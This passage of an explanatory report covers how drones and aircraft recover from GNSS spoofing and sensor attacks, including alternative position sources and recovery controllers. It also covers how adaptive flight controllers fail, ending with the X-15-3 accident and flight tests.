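With a bias of 10 degrees an hour, the error is about 17 metres after 60 seconds, almost the same as for the accelerometer. It grows to 137 metres after two minutes and about 17 km after ten minutes.

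These formulas apply to the bias that remains after correction. While GNSS is reliable, the filter can estimate the inertial sensors' biases and subtract them, which greatly reduces drift. If a spoofer has been feeding the filter false positions, those bias estimates may also be wrong.

An airliner's gyroscopes are roughly a thousand times better than the one in this example. Gerhard Berz, head of navigation at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, estimates in *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (2026) that a cruising airliner could lose GPS for up to 20 minutes, or up to an hour if the jammer is more powerful. If its estimated position drifted by one nautical mile an hour, it would be wrong by about 600 metres after 20 minutes and 1.9 km after an hour. That error is usually acceptable in cruise but much too large for lining up with a runway. A small drone with cheap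 sensors would need another source of position within a minute or two.

### Other sources of position

The figures below are rough values for good equipment in suitable conditions.

| Source | Typical error | What it needs | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-inertial navigation | About 1% of the distance flown | Light and a textured surface nearby | Fog, open water, manipulated images |
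| Image or terrain matching | Tens of metres | A current map and distinctive ground | Cloud, snow, changed landscapes |
| Magnetic map | Tens of metres to kilometres | A detailed magnetic survey | Magnetic noise from the aircraft, weak variations at high altitude |
| Ground beacons | Centimetres to hundreds of metres, depending on the system | A clear path to several transmitters | Limited coverage, jamming and false signals |

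In *visual-inertial navigation*, the inertial sensors follow fast movements and the camera limits their drift. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 9 km in ten minutes, so an error of 1% of the distance would be 90 metres, compared with 17 km from the gyroscope alone. The TAS-S detector switches to this kind of estimate when it flags GPS as unreliable. The error still grows because the system measures movement but doesn't recognise where the aircraft is.

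Image matching can stop that growth. The software compares the camera's view with stored satellite images and finds the position where they match best. Terrain matching does the same with a profile of ground heights. The error depends on the quality of the match, so a good match corrects drift that built up earlier in the flight.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi says its image-matching system has flown on five types of platform, by day and night. *When the Satellites Go Quiet, Something Else Has to Fly the Aircraft*, by Roura, reports that the system kept its position error below 50 metres over more than 50 km without GNSS while flying above 500 metres. When matching fails, the system tracks motion in the images, and if that fails too, it uses inertial sensors until matching works again.

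This claim comes from the developer rather than a published test, and it omits the number of flights, the failure rate and how TII measured the true position. It is also weak evidence of how well the method would work on delivery drones, which often fly below 120 metres. At 120 metres, a downward camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 140 metres wide, compared with nearly 580 metres from a height of 500 metres, so there are fewer landmarks to match. Roura acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and dust can block the view, and that dunes move and cities change after they are mapped.

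Magnetic navigation works in darkness and cloud. Rocks in the Earth's crust cause small local variations in the magnetic field, and the software compares the variations along the flight path with a map. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS in airborne and ground-based field trials* (2025), by Murat Muradoglu and colleagues at the Australian company Q-CTRL, reports a best final error of 22 metres in flight. The paper provides more evidence than a product announcement, but the company was testing its own sensor. Magnetic navigation is harder on a small electric drone, because the motors and wiring sit close to the magnetometer and produce changing magnetic fields.

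Ground beacons are a proven alternative for airliners. An aircraft with distance-measuring equipment sends a pulse to a ground station and times the reply to calculate its distance from the station. Distances to two or more stations give its position. The signals are much stronger than those from satellites, so they are harder to jam. But stations are often out of range at low altitude. A drone at 400 feet can receive a ground-level transmitter from only about 25 nautical miles away, even with no hills or buildings in between. Short-range beacons at a landing site can be far more accurate, but only near that site.

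A camera and a magnetic sensor are unlikely to fail for the same reason, whereas a second camera provides little protection against fog. The best combination of sensors also depends on the route. For a short flight over a town, visual-inertial navigation with image matching is probably the most practical. For a long flight over water, the aircraft needs much better inertial sensors or a radio signal it can receive throughout the flight.

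### Attacks on inertial sensors

Almost every alternative also uses inertial sensors, which an attacker can disturb too. The gyroscope in a small drone contains a tiny vibrating structure that moves slightly when the drone turns. Loud sound at the right frequency can shake it and produce a false reading. Researchers have also used sound to control the output of small accelerometers.

A false gyroscope reading is more urgent than a false position because the controller uses the gyroscope to keep the drone upright. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this on a real quadrotor whose gyroscope readings were changed in software. The drone was hovering, but the readings showed it rolling at 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, per second. The controller commanded an opposite roll to cancel the nonexistent one, and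 the drone turned over and crashed.

Carrying several gyroscopes helps if they are different models, because different models usually respond to different sound frequencies. Three identical gyroscopes could all give the same false reading and outvote a correct camera estimate. Sound weakens with distance, so a real attack on a moving drone would be much harder than changing numbers in its software. Protection is worthwhile even if acoustic attacks remain rare, because vibration from a damaged propeller can also disturb the sensors.

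### Virtual sensors

If no physical sensor can replace the unreliable one, the software can predict what it should read. Choi and colleagues call these predictions software sensors, and other researchers call them virtual sensors. The predictions come from a fitted vehicle model, as in control invariants, the detection method described earlier:

next state = *A* × current state + *B* × target

predicted output = *C* × current state + *D* × target

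The state includes position, velocity, angles and rates of rotation. The matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* hold the fitted coefficients, which describe both the vehicle's movement and its controller's response to a target. Other equations convert the output into sensor readings, such as a change in velocity into an accelerometer reading, or an altitude into an air pressure.

The model's predictions drift, so during normal flight the software resets the model to the real sensor readings at short intervals (0.575 seconds on one drone). The software also measures the average difference between the predicted and real readings during each interval and assumes that this difference, perhaps caused by a steady wind, will continue into the next. If the total difference within an interval exceeds a threshold, the software replaces the real readings with the predicted ones.

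The researchers tested two real vehicles (a quadrotor and a ground rover) and four simulated ones, injecting the attacks in software. The real quadrotor stayed close to its planned route when they shifted its GPS position by 20 metres during a flight through five waypoints. When they attacked all three gyroscopes during a hover, it wobbled but didn't crash.

The recovery is brief. In most tests, the vehicle stayed within 3 metres of its expected state for at least 10 seconds. This fell to 3 seconds when all the gyroscopes were under attack, although correcting the predictions with the accelerometer and magnetometer extended it. Strong wind also shortened it considerably. Choi and colleagues consider 10 seconds enough for a person to take over, citing studies in which drivers of highly automated cars took 3 to 7 seconds. An aircraft with no pilot available would need to find another source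 of position or start an emergency landing within that time.

A slow attack can also corrupt the model, because the software regularly resets it to the sensor readings. In one rover test, a GPS error of about a metre gradually pushed the rover to the right. The system didn't detect the attack until the rover turned. It then stopped the drift but couldn't correct the existing displacement.

With the chosen settings, the method raised no false alarms in 20 missions without an attack and detected the attack in all 20 missions with one. Twenty attack-free missions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about one mission in seven. In separate wind tests, only wind above 27 miles an hour pushed the model's error over the alarm threshold.

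*Optimal Probabilistic Recovery* (OPR) uses predictions to bring a drone back to a safe state. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which false GPS data make a drone's altitude appear too high, so the drone descends. OPR detects that the reported altitude doesn't fit the drone's control commands, predicts the altitude from a physical model, and steers the drone back into a chosen height range. One version ignores every sensor, and another ignores only the attacked one.

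In the paper's graphs, OPR reaches the target range more often than two older methods as sensor noise increases. Keeping the unaffected sensors brings the drone closer to the middle of the range. But the text gives no success rates, and the paper reports no tests with false alarms, so it is too early to say how useful OPR would be in service.

### Replacing the controller during an attack

Correcting sensor readings may not be enough if the controller reacts badly to the remaining errors. The usual controller on small drones, a *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) controller, bases its commands on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It resists a steady wind well, but a steady false reading can make it push harder and harder in the wrong direction.

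In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) found that, on a drone under repeated GPS attack, position errors of up to 0.2 metres led to roll commands of between −10 and +20 degrees. They trained a neural network on flights without attacks to predict the ordinary controller's commands from less sensitive inputs. The network and the controller run side by side, and if their commands differ too much, the network flies the vehicle until the attack ends.

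The researchers attacked GPS and gyroscope readings in 30 simulated missions. PID-Piper finished 25 of them within 10 metres of the destination and never crashed. Their own version of Choi and colleagues' method finished four and crashed or stalled in 11. On two real drones and a real rover, PID-Piper succeeded in about 87% of missions.

Choi and colleagues designed the software sensors to prevent an immediate crash for about 10 seconds, while PID-Piper had to finish the mission, so the comparison doesn't show that they failed at their intended task. The PID-Piper team also had to rebuild the software sensors because the original code wasn't public, so some of the failures may come from the rebuilt version.

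PID-Piper also had fewer and less harmful false alarms. In 30 missions without an attack, it took over unnecessarily in three and completed all three. The rebuilt software-sensor method took over in six, and three of those missions failed. Dash and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for PID-Piper because they count a false alarm only if it makes the mission fail. By the usual definition, the rate was 10% of missions, which still matters to an operator who wants to know how often control will change hands during normal flights.

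SpecGuard, a later system from the same laboratory, also replaces the controller, but adds rules that the vehicle must follow during recovery. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) wrote 12 rules, including staying above a minimum altitude, keeping a distance from obstacles and remaining inside a permitted area. They trained a policy to follow the rules, with a higher score for satisfying each one by a wider margin. The policy uses DeLorean's method for reconstructing an attacked sensor's readings from earlier data and a vehicle model.

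In simulation, SpecGuard completed about 92% of missions under sudden attacks and 90% under slow ones. It had no collisions in any mission, but it broke at least one rule in roughly one case in seven. In tests on real vehicles, with 20 missions each, a drone recovered in 90% of its missions and a rover in all of them. With so few missions, the drone's true recovery rate could be from about 70% to nearly 100%. The main tests attacked only one type of sensor at a time. When the researchers attacked GPS and gyroscopes together, SpecGuard failed to prevent rule violations in 24% of cases.

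Of these four systems, SpecGuard has the strongest evidence on false alarms. Its recovery controller broke no rules when deliberately triggered in 500 simulated missions without an attack. A version trained only on whether it had kept or broken each rule committed violations in about 25% of missions. This shows that switching to the recovery controller unnecessarily can be safe, but the paper didn't measure how often its detector would cause such a switch.

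A method's success rate depends heavily on the test conditions. PID-Piper had an 83% success rate against sudden attacks in its own paper, but less than 50% in the SpecGuard experiments. Against slow attacks, its success rate fell from 100% to about 40%. The SpecGuard experiments used a wider range of surroundings and required the vehicle to finish within 5 metres of its destination instead of 10. SpecGuard's 92% could fall too if another team tests it under harder conditions.

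SpecGuard also provides evidence against always leaving the controller unchanged. When Dash and colleagues used its reconstructed sensor data with the original controller, the recovery rate fell to 45.8%. In one GPS attack, the drone lost altitude and crashed. The reconstructed readings still contained errors, and the original controller probably reacted too strongly to them.

This result applies most directly when the software has only a model's prediction to use. A good camera or beacon estimate should have smaller errors than a prediction, and airliners routinely fly without GPS using the same flight controls. If a reliable measurement is available, it therefore makes sense to replace the sensor first and keep the controller. If only a prediction is available, a specially trained backup controller may be safer, but engineers need to test it with false alarms as well as attacks.

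### Letting GPS back in

GPS may remain unreliable after an attack ends, because the receiver may still hold a false time or false satellite data, and other equipment may have copied them. Berz gives a fuller breakdown of the 397 transatlantic flights, mentioned earlier, that were spoofed over the Black Sea. It uses the navigation integrity category (NIC) that aircraft broadcast with their position. A value of 7 or more means the true position should be within 0.2 nautical miles of the reported one, and 0 means the aircraft can't give a useful limit on the error.

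About 74% of the flights broadcast a value of at least 7 once they left the affected area. Roughly 16% recovered later, over Europe. The other 10%, about 40 flights, were still broadcasting 0 when they entered oceanic airspace, more than 3,000 km from the Black Sea.

These figures don't show how wrong each aircraft's position was, because an aircraft that broadcasts 0 may still navigate well with its inertial sensors. Berz also cites reports that crews can't always stop other systems from using GPS, and that some aircraft have to stay on the ground until engineers fully reset the receiver.

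Software on an autonomous aircraft could readmit GPS in five steps:

1. Keep recording its readings without using them, and wait for the receiver's gain and carrier-to-noise ratio to return to normal.
2. Restart the receiver and clear its stored time, position and satellite data. It then needs at least half a minute or so to collect new data from the satellites.
3. Compare GPS time with a clock that has been running independently.
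4. Compare both the GPS position and the movement it shows with an independent estimate for several minutes.
5. Return GPS to the state estimator with a low weight, and increase the weight gradually while the two continue to agree.

The fourth step needs both comparisons because the independent estimate will have drifted. Suppose a drone has flown 4.5 km by visual-inertial navigation, with a typical error of 1%, or 45 metres. A GPS position that is wrong by 100 metres could still appear to agree with that estimate. Over the next 30 seconds, the drone flies 450 metres, and the camera should measure that distance to within about 5 metres. If the false position drifts by 1 metre a second, the software can detect the resulting 30-metre difference. But a constant offset of 100 metres would pass, so the drone also needs an image match or a beacon before it relies on GPS near obstacles.

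The fifth step prevents a sudden manoeuvre. If the independent estimate has drifted by 90 metres, correcting it all at once makes the drone appear to jump 90 metres off its route, and the controller may bank sharply to return. The software can avoid this by planning a smooth path from the corrected position or by waiting until the drone has more room.

Choi and colleagues use a simpler rule. The software returns to the real sensor after the difference between the sensor's reading and the prediction has fallen below a second threshold a set number of times. This threshold is usually lower than the one that triggers recovery, so small fluctuations don't make the software switch back and forth. But their published algorithm keeps adding to the total difference during recovery and never resets it. As written, the total could not fall below the lower threshold, so the vehicle would never return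 to its real sensor. They tested mainly continuous attacks, which give the software little chance to return to the sensor.

An attacker can also switch off the spoofer, wait for the aircraft to readmit GPS, and start again. To guard against this, the software can require GPS to agree with the other sources for longer after each new alarm before readmitting it. If the other sources are good enough to finish the flight, it may be safest not to readmit GPS at all.

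### Finding somewhere to land

If the aircraft can't keep its position error within a safe limit, it has to land before the error exceeds that limit. The choice of site depends on remaining energy, wind, nearby people or obstacles, and how accurately the aircraft can find the site. Suppose a drone with only inertial sensors is directly above the centre of a field that extends 100 metres in every direction. With the accelerometer and gyroscope biases from the earlier example, and both errors in the same direction, its position could be wrong by almost 100 metres after 90 seconds, so it must be on the ground by then.

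A camera makes the task easier because the drone can steer towards a site in view without knowing its coordinates. A laser or radar altimeter can measure the drone's height above the surface. The drone still has to distinguish a clear roof from one with cables or people on it, and it needs a second site in case a closer view shows the first is unsafe.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose using a language model that can interpret images to choose the landing site. In their example, it has to choose among four buildings, two of which are crowded. The model marks possible landing areas on the image and gives a reason for each. A separate program would have to check that the drone can reach the chosen area safely, because the model could choose a site that is unsafe or out of range. The researchers have not yet tested the full system, and they list its response time and resistance to manipulated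 images as unsolved problems.

An attacker may want the drone to land. Dash and colleagues warn that an automatic landing may put a drone in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. If the drone can still navigate well enough, it may be better to leave the area first and land somewhere the attacker didn't choose.

TAS-S tested its landing-site finder in flight but not together with its spoofing detector, so it is still unknown whether a drone could detect spoofing, switch to its cameras and reach a safe site in a single flight. A stronger test would start the attack in flight, let the software choose the site, and measure how far from that site the drone lands. It should also include blocked sites and false alarms, because an unnecessary landing can endanger people on the ground.

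## Adjusting the flight controller in the air, and how that fails

Replacing a sensor doesn't help if the aircraft itself has changed. Ice can reduce a wing's lift, a collision can bend a control surface, and a failed actuator can leave the elevator stuck. A controller tuned for the undamaged aircraft may then respond too weakly or make the aircraft oscillate. *Adaptive control* is meant to correct this by changing the controller's parameters in flight in response to measured errors. Because it relies on those measurements, it is not meant to handle false ones.

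### A changed aircraft or a false reading

Suppose a controller commands a roll rate of 10 degrees a second and the gyroscope reads only 5. If the ailerons have lost half their effect, the reading is correct, and an adaptive controller will restore the commanded rate by doubling its commands. But if the ailerons are fine and the gyroscope reads half the true rate, the aircraft was already rolling at 10. The controller still doubles its commands, so the aircraft rolls at 20 while the gyroscope reads 10 and the controller detects no error.

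A controller that has only the gyroscope can't distinguish a weakened aileron from a false gyroscope reading. A second measurement, such as the movement of the horizon in a camera image, separates the two. A small test command can also help if the false reading is a constant offset, because doubling the command doubles the shortfall from a weakened aileron but leaves the offset unchanged. This test doesn't work if the gyroscope halves every reading, because that error also doubles with the command.

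The sensors an adaptive controller uses determine which attacks can corrupt its adaptation. Most adaptive flight controllers adjust the fast inner loop, which controls rotation and relies on gyroscopes. A GNSS spoofer can't directly corrupt the parameters this loop adapts, but an acoustic attack on a gyroscope can. If the slower loop that follows the route also adapts, a false position can corrupt it, as in the earlier example where the controller learns to correct for a crosswind that isn't there.

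### Model reference adaptive control

The most widely studied method, *model reference adaptive control*, gives the controller a simple mathematical model of how the aircraft should respond. The controller compares the aircraft's response with the model's and adjusts its own parameters to reduce the difference. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) traces the idea to a rule from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s, followed by designs based on stability proofs.

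A system with one moving quantity, *x*, is enough to show how it works. Here *u* is the control command, *r* is the desired value, and a prime means "rate of change":

aircraft: *x*′ = *ax* + *u*

reference model: *x*ₘ′ = −*m*(*x*ₘ − *r*)

control: *u* = −*kx* + *mr*

tracking error: *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ

update law: *k*′ = *gex*

The controller does not have the value of *a*, which describes how the aircraft behaves without control. If *a* is positive, any deviation grows. The designer chooses *m*, which sets how quickly the model responds, and *g*, which sets how quickly the controller adapts. The aircraft matches the model exactly when the gain *k* equals *a* + *m*. With *m* = 2, damage that changes *a* from −1 to +1 raises the ideal gain from 1 to 3.

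The update law moves *k* towards a suitable gain without measuring *a*. If *x* is positive and larger than the model's value, both *e* and *x* are positive, so *k* rises and the controller pushes back harder. If *x* is positive but smaller than the model's value, *k* falls.

The proof that this works uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like stored energy:

*V* = *e*² + (*k* − *a* − *m*)² / *g*

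It combines the tracking error with the error in the gain, and is zero only when both are zero. Working out its rate of change from the equations above gives

*V*′ = −2*me*²

The update law is chosen so that the terms containing the unknown *a* cancel. Because *V* can never increase, neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit, and a further step shows that the tracking error shrinks to zero if the command stays within limits. The proof doesn't show that *k* reaches its ideal value. The controller stops adjusting *k* once the error is zero, and in steady flight many values of *k* may give zero error.

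The proof also assumes that the aircraft follows an equation of the given form, with a constant *a* and a known response to *u*. It assumes that the actuators respond instantly and without limits, and that the sensor measures *x* exactly. No aircraft satisfies all of these assumptions, so the controller has to be judged by how badly it behaves when one of them fails.

### Adapting to a false reading

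Suppose *x* is the error in the aircraft's pitch angle, in degrees, and the controller should keep it at zero. The sensor has a constant false offset *d*, so it reports *y* = *x* + *d*. With *r* = 0, the control and update laws become

*u* = −*ky* and *k*′ = *gy*²

Since *y*² is never negative, *k* can only rise. With an accurate sensor, *y* would shrink to zero and *k* would stop. With a false offset, the aircraft settles where its natural tendency to diverge balances the control command:

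*x* = −*kd* / (*k* − *a*) and *y* = −*ad* / (*k* − *a*)

The measured error *y* gets smaller as *k* rises but never reaches zero, so *k* keeps rising. Putting this value of *y* into the update law and adding up the changes gives, approximately,

(*k* − *a*)³ = 3*ga*²*d*²*t*

With *a*, *g* and *d* all equal to 1, the figures are:

| Time | Gain *k* | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
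| 10 seconds | 4.1 | −0.32° | −1.32° |
| 1 minute | 6.6 | −0.18° | −1.18° |
| 10 minutes | 13.2 | −0.08° | −1.08° |
| 19.5 minutes | 16.2 | −0.07° | −1.07° |

Unlimited growth in *k* is harmless in the equations alone, but real actuators take time to move. If two stages between the command and the control surface each have a lag of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable when the gain *k* reaches about 16.2, after roughly 1,170 seconds. The aircraft then oscillates about 1.4 times a second, with growing amplitude. If the offset *d* is 3 degrees instead of 1, the time falls to about 130 seconds, because *d* is squared in the formula.

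The measured error is smallest just before the loop becomes unstable, so it can't be used as a warning. A fixed gain of 3 would leave a larger true error, 1.5 degrees, but would keep the aircraft stable indefinitely.

### Rohrs's counterexample and bursting

This failure can happen without an attacker, because every real sensor has some offset. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that a measurement disturbance at any frequency, including a constant offset, could make the gain grow without bound in the adaptive methods of the time. The rising gain then excites fast dynamics that the designer left out of the model, such as actuator lag or wing bending.

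The cause is the update law, which multiplies two signals and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain an oscillation at the same frequency and in step, with amplitudes *A* and *C*, their product averages *AC*/2, so the gain drifts steadily upwards. With *g* = 1 and both amplitudes at 0.1, the gain rises by 0.005 a second, or 18 in an hour.

In the group's best-known example, the controller was designed for a system with a single lag of one second. The real system also had a much faster, well-damped component that a designer could reasonably have ignored. With an ordinary fixed feedback gain, the loop would have stayed stable up to a gain of about 17. But at 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second, the complete system delays its response by half a cycle, so feedback meant to oppose an oscillation reinforces it. When the command contained an oscillation at that frequency,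 the adaptive gain grew until the system became unstable.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The stability proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the system's structure exactly and that nothing disturbed the system. The journal that published a version of this work (Rohrs and colleagues, 1985) added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because the work had already caused years of discussion.

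*Bursting* is a related failure that can occur after hours of normal operation. In steady flight the signals hardly change, so they don't contain enough information to identify the right parameters. Suppose the controller adapts both gains in *u* = −*kx* + *lr*, and that *x* and *r* both stay at 1. Gains of *k* = 3 and *l* = 2 give a command of −1, but so do *k* = 13 and *l* = 12. Noise can push the gains slowly from the first pair towards the second without affecting the flight. Once *k* passes the stability limit, the aircraft suddenly oscillates. The oscillation makes the signals vary enough to correct the gains, so they quickly return to sensible values and the aircraft settles down until the drift builds up again.

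A controller needs varied commands to learn the right parameters, but deliberately shaking an aircraft wears out its actuators and may be dangerous after damage. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) instead combines readings from the current flight with data collected beforehand. It tests the method on a simulated aircraft's pitch motion with steady and sinusoidal commands, and attributes the difference in results to the sinusoidal commands varying more.

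### Four ways to limit the drift

Control engineers have developed several repairs since the early 1980s. The false-offset example shows what each one achieves and what it costs.

A *dead zone* stops the adaptation when the measured error is small. If the controller ignores errors below 0.1 degrees, a 1-degree offset raises *k* only to 11, which is below 16.2. But a 3-degree offset would raise it to 31, so the loop would still become unstable. Widening the dead zone to 0.3 degrees would limit *k* to 11 for the 3-degree offset, but the controller would then ignore real errors three times as large. A designer can choose a dead zone for ordinary sensor errors, whose size is roughly known, but an attacker may be able to introduce larger ones.

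*Leakage* continually pulls the gain back towards zero, or towards a value chosen before the flight:

*k*′ = *gy*² − *sk*

With *s* = 0.001, a 1-degree offset makes *k* settle at about 10.7. A 3-degree offset would take it towards 21.5, again past the limit. Leakage also undoes the controller's correct adjustments. If the sensor recovers and the flight is calm, *k* will fall from 10.7 to below 1 in about 40 minutes. The aircraft is then unstable, and a deviation has to grow before the controller raises the gain again. Pulling the gain towards a safe starting value instead of zero avoids this for the undamaged aircraft, but a damaged one may need a different value.

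Bounding the gain protects against offsets of any size. If the software never lets *k* exceed 12, the gain can't reach this loop's stability limit of 16.2, however large *d* is. Engineers often implement the bound with *projection*, a mathematical step that removes the part of an update that would push a parameter outside its permitted range. But they have to know a safe range in advance, and damage can change it. If falling hydraulic pressure doubles each actuator lag to 0.2 seconds, the stability limit drops to 6.4, so a bound of 12 no longer protects the aircraft.

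The software can also freeze the adaptation when a detector raises an alarm, so that the controller doesn't learn from a sensor that is probably wrong. It should also restore a gain from before the suspected attack, because the controller may already have adapted to false data. But a false alarm can freeze the controller just when it needs to adapt. Suppose the gain is 3 and damage raises *a* from 1 to 4. The frozen controller can't keep the aircraft stable, although any gain between 4 and 7.2 would. Freezing also doesn't protect against an offset too small to trigger the alarm.

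Bounds are the best starting point for an aircraft that may face both damage and attack, because they don't depend on how large or obvious the false reading is. A dead zone for ordinary sensor noise and a freeze for strong alarms can then reduce the remaining drift. None of these repairs corrects the reading itself, so the aircraft still needs a trustworthy sensor. In the example, the true pitch error stays above 1 degree with each of them.

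Proving how much delay or extra gain an adaptive controller can tolerate took much longer than inventing the repairs. Matsutani, Lavretsky and colleagues argue that an adaptive system needs guaranteed performance under both before it can be certified for flight. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, calls the lack of practical stability margins a long-standing open problem. It offers a solution for linear systems in which sensors measure the full state, a condition that no longer holds when a sensor fails or is attacked.

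### L1 adaptive control

In ordinary model reference control, faster learning sends faster and larger changes to the actuators. *L1 adaptive control* puts a filter between the two. *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a clear account of its three parts, which are a state predictor, an adaptation law and a low-pass filter. In the one-quantity example, the aircraft's motion becomes

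*x*′ = −*mx* + *u* + *w*

where *w* collects everything that differs from the desired behaviour, including damage and wind. The three parts then work in sequence:

1. The predictor calculates how *x* should change, using the latest estimate of *w*.
2. The adaptation law compares this prediction with the measured *x* and quickly corrects the estimate.
3. The filter removes fast changes from the estimate, and the controller subtracts what remains from its command.

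If the filter has a bandwidth of 10 radians a second and the estimate is accurate, the controller cancels about 90% of a disturbance that repeats every six seconds. It leaves about 71% of one that repeats 1.6 times a second, and nearly all of one that repeats eight times a second. The actuators couldn't follow the fastest one well anyway, and trying to cancel it might make the aircraft unstable.

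*L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presents the method as combining fast adaptation with guaranteed robustness. In the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the method's developers say the filter separates the speed of learning from the robustness of the controller, so the learning can be as fast as the computer allows while the system still tolerates some delay.

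Critics dispute that the filter is useful. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) found in *L1-Adaptive Control* that, for a simple system whose full state could be measured, adding the filter worsened both performance and the calculated stability margins compared with the standard method. They also warned that very fast adaptation makes the equations hard for a flight computer to solve accurately and makes the controller less robust to dynamics missing from the model. Ortega and Panteley (2014) argued in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* that the controller converges to an ordinary proportional-integral controller (PID without the derivative term), which engineers could design without any adaptation.

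The developers rejected these conclusions in a detailed rebuttal on a University of Illinois website. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), a paper that applies L1 control to electrical networks, mostly agrees with them. It disagrees that the filter reduces robustness, but accepts that very high adaptation gains can make the equations difficult to solve numerically.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a fair comparison. Removing the filter can improve the margins in a simple model, but the filter limits fast commands that such a model may not penalise. The critics' comparison with a proportional-integral controller should also be tested in flight, because switching L1 on and off shows whether it helps a particular aircraft, but not whether a well-tuned conventional controller would have helped as much.

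When the sensor has a false offset *d*, the predictor in L1 control treats it as an extra disturbance of size *md*, and the controller cancels it. The measured value then reaches the target *r*, while the true value settles at *r* − *d*. A 1-degree offset therefore makes the pitch angle wrong by 1 degree. L1 control does avoid the failure in the earlier example, where the unprotected update law kept raising the gain until the loop became unstable.

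### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that reached more than 350,000 feet. At that height there is almost no air for the control surfaces to act on, and their effect increases rapidly during re-entry. To cope with this, one of the three X-15s, X-15-3, carried an adaptive control system called the MH-96. It used a reference model for the desired response, but it adapted in a simpler way than the Lyapunov-based method and had no stability proof. It raised its gain until the control loop was about to oscillate, then lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set size.

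This worked well on most flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the MH-96 flew 65 times and compensated for large changes in the aircraft's behaviour. Pilots rated its handling about the same as the fixed-gain X-15s' in most phases of flight, but better in thin air. During re-entry it damped oscillations earlier, before the forces on the aircraft rose.

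The same report shows how easily the gain changer could go wrong. Electrical noise could look like an oscillation and make it reduce the gain. On one flight, this degraded control so much that the pilot switched to manual thrusters. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the signal that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose too far. On two flights, the pitch commands used all the available movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll, and the pilot briefly lost roll control.

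On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams launched in X-15-3 on a flight to about 260,000 feet. One minute later, an experiment's electric motor began arcing in the thin air and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. According to a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft drifted in yaw while ground controllers repeatedly told him the flight looked good. About four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

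The aircraft came out of the spin after about half a minute, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident up to that time to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

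Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the accident to the arcing motor, which managers had not required anyone to test under high-altitude conditions. They also blame a cockpit instrument that showed different quantities in two modes, the lack of a reliable backup display, and ground controllers who had signs of trouble but didn't abort the flight. But they attribute the final break-up to loads from the limit cycle, a known tendency of the MH-96 at high gain. They conclude Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. Relying on the pilot for this step is a poor safeguard when instruments are failing, the workload is heavy, and the controller can destroy the aircraft in seconds.

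Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight in simulation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008). They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle, much like the real one. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. Their newer controller, which had a Lyapunov stability proof and allowed for limits on actuator movement, completed the simulated flight under the same fault.

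Their claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller goes well beyond this evidence. The simulation assumed the 80% loss, and the new controller was designed for exactly that kind of loss. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic loop, which left out his misleading display. Most X-15 flights didn't use the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, a later paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

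In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and gave more weight to the combination of electrical, instrument and control failures. Orr argues in a 2015 NASA article that simulation alone might have missed the limit cycle. His team found it with *describing-function analysis*, an older method that approximates how a system with limits on its movement responds to an oscillation and predicts when that oscillation will sustain itself as a limit cycle.

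### Flight tests with deliberate failures

Later flights tested adaptive controllers against specific failures, with a safety pilot or a conventional controller ready to take over. Test pilots usually rate handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. They also look for *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. An adaptive controller can increase this risk because the aircraft's response changes while the pilot is learning to fly it.

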